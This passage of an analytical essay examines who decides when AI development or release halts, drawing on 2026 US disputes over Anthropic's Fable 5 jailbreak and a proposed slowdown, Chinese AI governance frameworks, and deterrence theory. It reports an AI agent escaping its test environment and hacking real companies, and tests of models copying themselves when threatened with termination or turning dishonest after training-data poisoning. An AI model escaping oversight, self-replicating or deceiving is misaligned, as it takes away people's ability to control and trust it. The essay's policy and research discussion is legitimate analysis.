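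Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable. IAPP, citing Politico, names Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among those on the calls, and reports that they thought Amazon's findings were proof enough. Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, but Amodei wouldn't withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a more powerful related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

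Anthropic published its objection the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood the jailbreak to consist essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyberattacks. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

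The two sides had seen some of the same evidence and were probably counting different things. Suppose an attacker who tricks Fable can find 100 flaws, and models already on sale could find 95 of them. Anthropic would count the five that Fable adds. An official who counts everything an attacker can find with Fable would count all 100, and so see a danger 20 times as large. The smaller number is the right one for deciding whether to withdraw a single model, because attackers could still find the other 95 flaws without it.

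Officials' one good reply was that a way around the safeguards might expose the abilities Anthropic had warned about. Two months earlier, Anthropic had declared that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. But the demonstration that Anthropic described didn't expose those abilities, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern. On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better estimate of the danger, but it still had to comply with the directive.

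Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a clear and fair process based on technical facts. The White House presented the directive as a last resort. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and his former AI and crypto czar, said the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused, and he denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

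In the last week of June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the conditions from a letter by Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. None of the published conditions required Anthropic to prove that Fable could resist every jailbreak, which Anthropic thought no developer could yet do. The government seems to have tolerated the remaining risk once Anthropic had promised to cooperate and the controls could be reimposed.

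According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. It would be a mistake to classify Lutnick's remark as a finding about loss of control, since the dispute was about who could misuse the model.

Anthropic had refused a request and then received an order. In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied without an order, though Altman complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market in under a day, so its request carried more weight than an ordinary appeal. The request to OpenAI also makes hostility to Anthropic a weaker explanation for the government's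 actions in June than in February, since a company on good terms with the Pentagon faced a similar demand.

Neither measure halted training. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, which may have slowed some of its research, but the company could still build their successors. The June events are therefore evidence of how much danger it takes for American officials to interrupt a model's release, but not its development.

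### The September quarrel over a slowdown

In the next dispute, the positions were reversed. In September, after July's hack by OpenAI's agents and the staff letter, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. They worried more that developers might fail to control their own systems than about what foreigners might do with a model.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social, his social media platform. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and listed them as hoaxes alongside the Russia investigation and climate change. The same day he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and assured the audience that robots would not take over. He also argued that any slowdown would waste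 America's lead over China.

He asked why company heads would call for rules that could cripple their own businesses, and he treated the request as suspicious. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of stoking fear of AI to get rules that would favour the company. He and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation timed for the election season.

Basu reports another post, in which Trump wrote that AI needs no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The post contains almost no estimate of danger, but it is more useful to an analyst than the word "hoax" because Trump is unusually direct about the decision rule. He thinks one person's threshold should count. About ten days later he was still calling for AI to be left "exactly where it is". Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's.

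Other senior officials had described the technology very differently. On 30 June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Cairncross and Bessent had pressed Amodei for hours over a single jailbreak. The officials' statements are compatible with the president's, though they may have disagreed about the danger. Nuclear weapons are dangerous because of the people who might use them, and they don't escape from their owners. Sacks defended the June directive and dismissed the September warnings, apparently without seeing a contradiction.

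Congress could, in principle, have overruled Trump. At the end of August, at least two major bipartisan bills on AI safety and regulation were moving through the House and Senate, so some Republicans were ready to legislate on a subject that the president would soon call a hoax. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political group in favour of AI safety, told CNN that major legislation would pass within eight months. But Ashley Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that in September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, preferred to talk about a partnership with AI companies.

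The companies didn't agree on a law either. OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The companies had all called for a slowdown, which hid their different views of who should decide when to slow down. If Trump vetoed a bill, it would need two-thirds of both chambers to become law.

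### Whether one rule fits the year

The disputes can now go side by side, with OpenAI's own pause after the July hack included for comparison.

| Date | Who judged what too dangerous | Who prevailed | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to September | Anthropic: autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Anthropic over its terms, the Pentagon over its purchases | Contract, procurement law, courts |
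| April | Anthropic: general access to Mythos | Anthropic | Control of its own model |
| May | Security officials: release without testing | Industry's allies, for 12 days | The president's refusal to sign |
| 12 June | Senior officials: foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Senior officials | Export controls |
| Late June | The government: wide release of GPT-5.6 | The government, for a time | A request |
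| July and August | OpenAI: some of its own training | OpenAI | Control of its own training |
| September | Company heads: development at full speed | The president | Refusal to support a slowdown |

In June the government was more alarmed about misuse than the developer was, and in September the president was less alarmed about loss of control than the developers were. The decision rule need not have changed between the two disputes. A president who fears Chinese hackers and doesn't believe in rogue AI would have wanted both to restrict foreign access to American models and to let American companies build faster, and the aim of staying ahead of China would justify both policies.

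The simplest rule that fits these events is that the president decides. Trump ended the government's use of Anthropic's products with a social media post, and within days agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were removing Claude. He stopped an executive order that had taken months to prepare, and then signed one. In September no agency publicly took the companies' side against him.

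There are two difficulties with this. Judge Lin blocked Trump's February directive, so a president's wish doesn't prevail where a court finds it unlawful. And the published accounts of 12 June describe Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick running the affair, but don't indicate what Trump thought about the jailbreak. They may have acted on his instructions or only without his objection. If he only didn't object, whichever senior official was most alarmed set the relevant threshold in June.

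That suggests another rule, that whoever holds a usable legal power decides. It explains why the June directive dealt with foreign nationals. Officials were worried about hacking in general, but the powers they had ready were export controls. It also explains why Anthropic could hold out for six months over a contract but gave way within hours over an export, and why the companies, which had no such power over one another, got nothing in September.

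But officials don't always use the powers they have. Hegseth had threatened in February to invoke the Defense Production Act, and a president who feared loss of control could have tried it in September, though the result in court was uncertain, but nobody with the power wanted to. The GPT-5.6 case is awkward in a different way, because OpenAI limited its release without an order. Officials decided whether to act based on their own estimates of the danger, and their legal powers determined how quickly and in what form they could.

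The third possibility is that the developers decide by default, which describes most days of 2026. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos and then to release Fable. OpenAI paused some training and later restarted it. No official is known to have halted a training run. This description is wrong only where the government chose to intervene, as it did in June over the release of two companies' models.

The July hack offers a rough test of all three, because the same officials faced something close to a loss of control six weeks after the Fable directive. An AI system had left its test environment and broken into real companies, whereas Fable's jailbreak had exposed a few known flaws. If officials had responded to the size of the danger regardless of its kind, they should have responded more strongly to the hack. OpenAI itself decided on the training pause that followed. The comparison is imperfect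 because the system that escaped was still being tested, and export controls are an obvious tool for a product on sale to foreigners. The contrast still fits the view that American officials act early on misuse and leave loss of control to the companies.

For misuse, the rule is roughly that a developer decides first and a small group of senior officials can overrule it within a day, unless the president stops them. The effective threshold for a release is the lower of the developer's and the officials'. It was low in June, when one narrow jailbreak was enough to meet it.

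For loss of control, American development stops only if the president orders it, Congress forces it, or every frontier developer stops by choice. If Congress does not act, the effective threshold is the president's or the most permissive developer's, whichever is lower. In the earlier example, the most permissive of five developers would stop near 72 on the scale of capability and the president at 90, so development would end near 72. It would still end there if the president decided that no level of AI was dangerous.

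Trump's scepticism must make some difference, although that arithmetic gives it none. In September the company heads were asking for a slowdown that everyone would join. Like the states in the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a company may be willing to pause only if its rivals do. Suppose all five companies would accept a stop at 50 if it bound the others, but without a binding rule the last of them would continue to 72. A president who supports the rule would then lower the stopping point from 72 to 50, even if his own threshold stays at 90.

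So the developers decide by default, and the president decides whether that continues. This fits what happened in both June and September. It also fits Trump's claim to be the only guardrail, though perhaps not in the way he meant, because his main influence on loss of control in 2026 came from declining to create any other guardrail. Adding up the fears of company heads would badly mispredict when the United States will stop, since they called for a slowdown and were releasing new models within the same season.

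The conclusion rests on seven disputes in one year, under one president, and several had more than one cause. Lin found that officials acted in February to make an example of a critic, so that case is weak evidence about whose estimate of AI danger governs. The most informative test would come if Lutnick or Cairncross feared that a model might escape its developer's control while Trump still called such fears a hoax. If the officials used export controls and Trump let the order stand, their threshold would govern loss of control as well as misuse. If he reversed the order, an analyst could be much more confident that the president's threshold governs.

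## Applying the method to China

American officials and AI companies spent 2026 arguing in court filings, interviews and posts on Truth Social. Chinese officials rarely argue in public, so an analyst of China has many official texts but few recorded disputes to test them against. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen most senior members of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is a translation of the account by Xinhua, the state news agency, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Xinhua summarised Xi Jinping's speech at length but reported only that the other members listened studiously to a professor's lecture and "engaged in discussion".

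Several bodies below the Politburo share responsibility for AI. Xi chairs the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), regulates AI services. Another party commission, created in 2023, directs science and technology. The industry ministry and the state planning agency oversee AI companies and computing infrastructure, while the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) watch for threats from abroad. Most of the country's leading models come from private companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. The party doesn't publish the proceedings of its commissions, so an analyst can't record separate danger estimates for their members.

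### What Xi has said about control

Xi's April 2025 speech was mostly about chips, software, data, finance and talent, but one paragraph was about danger. He said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and that China must build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, pointed out that the leadership had never called AI's risks unprecedented before. Safety usually gets only a sentence or two in such documents. Xi gave it a paragraph, but he did not name a technology or describe a scenario.

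Xi's speech refers to control in two senses. In CSET's translation, he calls for an "autonomously controllable" base of AI hardware and software. DigiChina's editor explains that the Chinese phrase means independence from troublesome foreign suppliers, though the English sounds as if it is about autonomous machines. Later in the speech, Xi asks for the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", meaning control of AI itself. Leaders had already used that formula at the Politburo's first AI session in 2018, before large language models were widely known. An analyst who counted mentions of control would therefore mix fear of an American embargo with fear of AI, and would include a concern from 2018 that was almost certainly not about superintelligence.

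Xi was more explicit in 2026. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he stressed that AI must always stay under human control. At the White House on 24 September, he said that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He also wanted them to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In these remarks Xi addressed both loss of control and misuse, but he did not give a probability, a level of capability or an acceptable risk for either.

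"Human control" may also mean control by the party. When the Politburo studied the internet in November 2025, Xi seemed to regard AI more as a help than a threat to the party's control of online discussion, according to the introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025). A leader who sincerely wants AI under human control could be thinking of chatbots or of machines that nobody can switch off.

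### What the regulators wrote

Chinese regulators have described loss of control in much more detail. On 15 September 2025 two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes its statement that sudden leaps in AI's intelligence "cannot be excluded". According to the framework, an AI might then gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". Like Coxon's "could", this wording doesn't estimate how likely that outcome is.

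*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the remedies proposed in a nonbinding framework that covers nearly 30 risks. An appendix to the framework lists human control first among its principles, and the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer judge that politically sensitive content, one of the party's oldest worries, has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

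Sheehan and Singer think the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience, although it came with an official English translation. The CAC launched it during a Chinese cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and officials had turned parts of the first version into technical standards within a year. This is good evidence that the framework matters inside China, but weaker evidence about loss of control, because the standards that Sheehan and Singer report as finished concern the labelling of AI-generated content. A later standard for grading AI risks may provide more evidence. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write it, with a system's level of intelligence as one of three grading factors.

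### Red lines at a laboratory and a company

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has come closer to writing down thresholds. With Concordia AI, it publishes the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the regulators' document, though both are now at version 2.0. The laboratory's framework sets "red lines", which are outcomes no developer should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) set out the yellow line and presented it as a complement to American company policies such as Anthropic's.

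*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line in the laboratory's first round of tests. Models have improved greatly since. In a later paper with the same title, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eight Chinese and five American models up to the end of January 2026. They found that corrupting just 1–5% of the training examples could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Some AI agents picked up unsafe habits as they added to their own memory and tools, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. The laboratory also tested whether models would copy themselves to other machines when threatened with termination. Some Chinese researchers are therefore testing directly for loss of control, but other organisations own the models and can release them.

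One of those owners, Z.AI, now has its own policy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out rules that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A model in the green zone gets a full release, and one in the yellow zone gets a restricted or gradual release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends its release. The framework also mentions limits on development as a possible measure in the red zone, but does not prescribe them for open-weight models.

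Z.AI had already held back one model, GLM-5.3, because it could be used for harm as well as good. The company first let vetted security partners test it, then gave other users access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Like Anthropic with Mythos, Z.AI could do this simply because it possessed the model.

For the Z.AI thresholds, Tse and colleagues also weigh what a model can do, who might use it and where against how much harm a society can absorb. If Chinese banks and hospitals repaired their software, Z.AI could release a model in 2027 that it would have withheld in 2026. A rival that tracked only capability would wrongly conclude that Z.AI had become more tolerant of risk.

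The weak point is loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their risk analysis because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They rely instead on the laboratory's framework, under which a model that crossed the loss-of-control red line would stay unreleased. But they observe that many of the laboratory's procedures rely on the developer still being able to restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. If an open-weight model proved uncontrollable only after release, neither framework would give Z.AI a way to stop it. In his July speech, Xi both encouraged open-source AI and called for permanent human control, and the two aims may conflict.

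### Security services, soldiers and scientists

The evidence about the security services is thin. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports, second-hand, that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security. It also describes official wariness of closed American models such as Mythos. That wariness would match the American threat assessment, which treats the other country as the danger.

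The Cairo Review reports that official Chinese texts on military AI call for "safe, reliable, controllable" systems and give the state final say over their use. Chinese scholars of the subject worry first about autonomous weapons making conflict more likely, then about strategic stability, and only in the longer term about superintelligence. This ranking reflects when they expect each danger to arise, so it doesn't show how much risk the PLA's planners would accept. The essay found no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved with the military, in contrast to Anthropic's work for American agencies. If they aren't, the PLA may know less than the Pentagon about how frontier models behave.

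Some senior scientists have openly warned about AI. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed a statement in Venice in 2024 warning that loss of human control could be catastrophic for all humanity. In DigiChina's collection, Scott Singer suggests that Xi borrowed his description of AI as a public good from the same statement, which would mean the scientists' language had reached him. This is weak evidence, because Chinese diplomats use the phrase about many things. Singer also calls the AI safety movement a minority in Chinese technology policy.

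### Whether China's leaders expect superintelligence

Specialists disagree about whether China's leaders take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in 2025 that Beijing expects to win by spreading AI through the economy and regards AGI as elusive. She pointed out that since ChatGPT appeared, the government has worked to make computing power and data available across the country rather than put its main resources behind a few chosen AGI developers.

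Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read Xi's call, in the same speech, to master advanced chips as a response to American ambition. He thought the leadership probably saw falling behind as an existential threat when the United States seemed to be racing for AGI and a decisive advantage. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute took a position between them. She thought officials would tacitly support AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safeguards.

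Loke's evidence about resources is the strongest of these, because a government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest would have good reason to concentrate its scarce chips in one project. It isn't conclusive, since China might run such a project in secret. Helen Toner of CSET added that Xinhua's report didn't mention AGI, superintelligence or even language models, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialised in older fields such as computer vision. These omissions are weaker evidence because, as Toner says, the leaders plainly knew about language models, which Chinese regulators had been writing rules for.

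Five months after the speech, the regulators' framework described leaps in intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence his company's ultimate goal. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". But the new name applies to all AI, so it doesn't show what either man expects AI to become. There is now fairly good evidence that regulators and company heads take superintelligence seriously, but the economic reading of Xi's own view is still the safer one.

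If Loke is right, neither theory of deterrence describes Beijing well. Xi would not fear an escaped AI enough to stop Chinese projects, or expect an American superintelligence soon enough to sabotage it. If Triolo is right, Xi mainly fears losing, so China would be slower to halt its own AI development and quicker to attack a rival's.

### Who could halt a training run

China's licensing rules apply late in a model's development. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with regulators for many services offered to the public, but exempt research and development that the public can't use. These rules therefore let the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) keep a model off the market, but don't give it authority over training.

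Control of computing power reaches further. The Cairo Review lists the allocation of computing power among Beijing's levers, along with data rules, procurement and informal guidance, and notes plans for national monitoring of computing capacity. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, apparently to reduce dependence on American suppliers. A similar instruction could deprive a training run of chips, though only slowly if the developer already owned enough of them.

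Party committees inside companies have less formal power than foreigners often assume. The party's constitution lets the committee of a state-owned enterprise discuss and decide major matters. In a private company, the committee's task is to guide the firm and see that it obeys the law. A private company's committee could warn officials about a dangerous training run, but its formal role does not include stopping it.

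A direct order from above would be the fastest method. In November 2020, regulators halted a share sale of more than $34 billion by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. A government able to do that could presumably stop a training run in a day. But the orders to Ant and to Nvidia's customers concerned finance and industrial policy, so they are evidence of the state's power, not of its danger threshold for AI.

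The Cairo Review expects Beijing to tighten its control of AI after a major safety or political incident, in a crisis over Taiwan, or if a vital company resisted guidance. Another trigger would be evidence that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still depended on private firms whose incentives did not match the state's. The first steps would probably be stricter licensing, mandatory government access and control over computing power. If American progress were the trigger, the purpose might well be to catch up, so a foreign observer who saw Beijing take over a laboratory's chips couldn't conclude that it meant to stop the work.

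### Whether a centralised state has one threshold

Older research on Chinese policymaking gives reason to doubt the assumption of a single threshold even in China, which looks like the best case for it, as Delaney suggests, because one party holds so many levers of power. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam. They found that below the top leaders, ministries and provinces of similar rank couldn't give one another binding orders. A project needed agreement among many of them, and any dispute they couldn't settle had to go up to someone who outranked them all. Scholars call this pattern fragmented authoritarianism.

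Xi has concentrated power since then, partly through the commissions he chairs, so a ministry probably couldn't resist a decision he had made. But his decisions depend on what information reaches him. Even under strong central authority, the officials closest to the new coronavirus outbreak waited for permission to speak about it. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that, as a local official, he had needed authorisation before he could disclose information about the virus.

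The effective threshold is the higher of the leader's own threshold and the level of capability at which someone with access to the leader raises the alarm. Suppose that, on the 0-to-100 scale of capability, Xi would stop development at 40 if he knew the facts. A state laboratory would raise the alarm at 30 but cannot reach him. The CAC can reach him and would raise the alarm at 50. Development then stops at 50, although Xi alone decides and his own threshold is lower. If the CAC were busy with political content and missed the danger, and the industry ministry raised the alarm at 70, development would stop at 70. If Xi's own threshold were 80, development would stop at 80 whichever of these bodies reported first.

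Fragmentation therefore matters most if Xi is more cautious than the officials who report to him. His public statements about human control are consistent with that but don't establish it. Until someone warns of a danger, Chinese developers decide by default, as American ones do, and Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 is consistent with this. But Xi probably wouldn't need consent from a court or legislature to overrule them.

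The threshold at which Xi would order sabotage may depend on when others warn him. Warnings about an American project would presumably come from the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, which look for foreign threats, while warnings about a Chinese one would have to come from civilian regulators, laboratories or the companies themselves. Suppose the ministry raised the alarm about an American system at 35, and the CAC raised it about a Chinese system at 50. If Xi's personal threshold were 40 for both, he would act against the American project at 40 but let the Chinese one continue to 50. American officials might take this for hypocrisy, even though the difference arose because Xi heard about one danger sooner than the other.

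## Reading the threshold from abroad

A government that wants to deter a rival has to forecast the rival's effective threshold without seeing its decision rule. Suppose foreign analysts study the state with five actors, whose thresholds ran from 40 for the safety team to 90 for the president. The analysts know all five thresholds but not the rule. They give a 20% chance that any actor can halt development alone (an effective threshold of 40), a 30% chance that a majority decides (60) and a 50% chance that the president decides (90).

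Their average forecast is

0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 71,

with a standard deviation of about 20. Nobody in the state has a threshold of 71, and none of the three rules would stop development there. The analysts do better to give their own leader the three possibilities and the probability of each. If that leader plans to order sabotage when the project reaches 80, the useful number is the chance that the state will stop by itself first, which is 50%.

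### What actions and statements add

Then the project passes 70 and work continues. Under a veto or a majority vote, work should have stopped already, but the analysts can't exclude either rule, because they may have mismeasured the project or misjudged somebody's threshold. They judge continued work to be nine times as likely if the president decides as under either of the other rules. The odds on the presidential rule were even, so they become nine to one, a probability of 90%. The average forecast rises to about 86 and the standard deviation falls to 12. The chance that the state will stop by itself before 80 is now about 10%.

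Statements usually change such a forecast much less. If the head of the safety team calls the project reckless, the analysts learn almost nothing about the rule, because the head would say so under any of the three rules. The president might announce that the decision belongs to the president alone. Presidents like to say this even where others can stop them, so the analysts might think the announcement only 1.5 times as likely if it is true as if it is false. That raises the probability of the presidential rule from 50% to 60% and the average forecast from 71 to 75. It would take more than five independent announcements of that kind to match the one action as evidence, and repeated announcements from the same president would not be independent.

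Past disputes can also help a rival work out who decides, provided that the possible decision rules predicted different outcomes. If all five actors wanted a halt and development halted, the rival learns nothing about who decides. It learns most when the actors disagreed and some of them lost.

American officials seem to have weighed evidence in roughly this way during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union tried to force Western troops out of the city. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used statistical learning methods to analyse more than 18,000 declassified documents from the crisis. Soviet actions influenced the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than Soviet statements did. Private statements had more influence than public ones, which were noisier. The documents can show which signals persuaded the White House, but those signals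 may still have been misleading.

Disputes at home can also affect what foreigners expect. In August 1981 President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, tested this by asking survey respondents how firmly leaders with varying records would stand in an international crisis. Violently suppressing protests raised expectations of firmness as much as having fought in an earlier crisis. In a second experiment, domestic choices again mattered, although no single one mattered as much as a past crisis.

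Goldfien and colleagues argue that a leader fighting for something important at home has less attention for impressing foreigners, so the leader's domestic choices reveal more of their real disposition. That is a good reason to study how a president treats a company that refuses an order. But the experiments measured expected willingness to use force, which bears more on a state's threshold for sabotage than on its threshold for halting its own project.

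### Whether open disagreement helps a rival

An open society gives foreign analysts far more disputes to study. Political scientists have long argued about whether that helps the analysts. Quincy Wright, in his *Study of War*, thought democracies were bad at making threats because domestic critics cast doubt on the threats, while autocracies could hide their divisions.

Kenneth Schultz reversed this argument in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). In his model, a government and an opposition party each declare whether they support using force, and the rival state learns from both. The opposition wants to win the next election, so it has little reason to help the government bluff. If a war would be unpopular or bring heavy losses, the opposition gains by opposing the government's threat, which exposes a bluff. If the threat looks likely to succeed with few losses,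 the opposition gains by supporting it, so that the government can't take all the credit.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of a government's threats are genuine, and that the opposition supports 90% of the genuine ones and 20% of the bluffs. A rival that hears the opposition support a threat can raise its estimate that the threat is genuine from 50% to 82%. If the opposition objects, the estimate drops to 11%. In a state where the opposition must support every threat, the estimate stays at 50%.

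In *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, Schultz looked for both effects in about 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimated that becoming a democracy lowers the probability that a state starts a crisis by a third to a half, as expected if democracies find it harder to bluff. When democracies did start crises, their targets were roughly 30% less likely to respond with military action. In a separate set of 56 attempts to deter an attack on a smaller partner, democracies did best when all the major opposition parties backed the threat.

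Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, also had to rule out a rival explanation, that democracies are more peaceful simply because voters punish leaders for wars. The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about the target. If elections merely make war politically risky for leaders, targets should doubt democratic threats and resist them more often. If open politics reveals which threats are genuine, targets should resist less, as they did in disputes from 1816 to 1980. When a major power threatened a minor one over a policy, for example, the estimated chance of military resistance was 34% if the major power was not a democracy and 25% if it was. The effect was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when he included disputes during the world wars. Targets may also have resisted less because democracies chose to threaten states that were likely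 to give way, a possibility that Schultz could rule out only tentatively.

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 1999. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they studied seven crises in which neither side wanted war, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969. Four led to war anyway, and openness often made matters worse.

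Before the June 1967 war, Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser could follow Israel's politics in the press. It stressed Israeli leaders' most belligerent statements but also reported that the public was divided over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. Finel and Lord argue that he had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed.

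Finel and Lord make a similar argument about Fashoda, where Britain and France nearly fought over the Upper Nile in 1898. Newspapers in both countries played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks, while the governments kept talking in secret until France backed down. Finel and Lord suspect that without the newspapers the crisis might never have happened.

Sir Henry Fowler, of the opposition Liberals, gave a different account of Fashoda. *British Affairs*, a February 1899 news report in Papers Past, summarises a speech in which he said that his party's stand had convinced France that Britain was in earnest. Fowler was praising his own side, so his word doesn't prove much. But his account is what Schultz's theory predicts, and it is compatible with Finel and Lord's, because the newspapers could have inflamed the crisis and the opposition's support could still have helped to end it.

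The theories also differ in what they assume about the foreign reader. In Schultz's theory, a rival state hears two parties, knows what each wants and knows that voters will judge them. Nasser heard many people and had no reliable way to decide how much weight to give each. A foreign reader of an American dispute over AI is closer to Nasser, because companies, their staff, agencies, legislators and the president all speak. Their motives are also harder to infer than an opposition party's wish to win an election.

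### Later tests

The statistical case that democracies make more effective threats has weakened since Schultz made it. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the most widely used data sets and found few successful democratic threats. Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies?* (2012) quotes their finding that most apparent democratic "victories" in the data were not successful threats. This damages the claim that democracies win more often, but does less damage to the narrower claim that an opposition's support or dissent carries information in a particular crisis.

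A recent experiment also found no democratic advantage. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country that wanted the United States to leave a military base. A threat raised the share who expected an attack by 22 percentage points if the country was a democracy and by 24 if it was a dictatorship, a difference that chance could easily explain. Respondents also thought that democratic leaders and dictators would lose about the same amount of support at home by backing down. The scenario didn't include an opposition party, so the experiment couldn't test Schultz's main mechanism. But it suggests that ordinary people don't find a foreign threat more credible merely because the country holds elections.

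Schultz also assumed that the opposition only sends signals. In *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, Shea, Teo and Levy (2014) use the undeclared naval war between the United States and France that began in 1798 to argue that an opposition which controls political resources can limit what the government can do. Dissent may therefore show a foreign observer that a threat is unpopular, or it may come from someone who can block the action. A senator's speech against sabotaging a Chinese datacentre would be weak evidence that the attack won't happen if the president could order it anyway, and much stronger evidence if the senator controlled the money for it.

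Political divisions at home can lower confidence abroad in a country's promises, even when it is clear who has the formal power to decide. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, surveyed people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain about American promises to protect allies with nuclear weapons. Political polarisation and divided government reduced confidence in those promises, although the president alone can order nuclear use. Which party held power made little difference. The survey covered only the United States and friendly countries, and a rival might draw other conclusions from the same divisions.

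Some of the noise comes from inside the government sending the message. Casler and Jost (2025) compare India before and after reforms to how its leaders worked with foreign policy officials. In 1962 information flowed poorly between the two groups, officials garbled the leadership's meaning in negotiations with China, and Beijing's inaccurate assessments helped lead to war. By 1965 leaders and officials were in regular contact. India sent Pakistan clear messages during that year's war, and the two countries reached an understanding at the Tashkent summit in 1966. India was a democracy in both years, so openness can't explain the difference.

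An analyst can combine these findings by separating the debate among officials before a decision from the government's message after it. The debate helps a rival who knows what each speaker wants and who won previous disputes, but confusion about what the leader has decided helps nobody. Casler and Jost's example of such confusion is the 2017 crisis over North Korea's nuclear weapons, when White House officials contradicted the president.

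### Soviet fear in 1983

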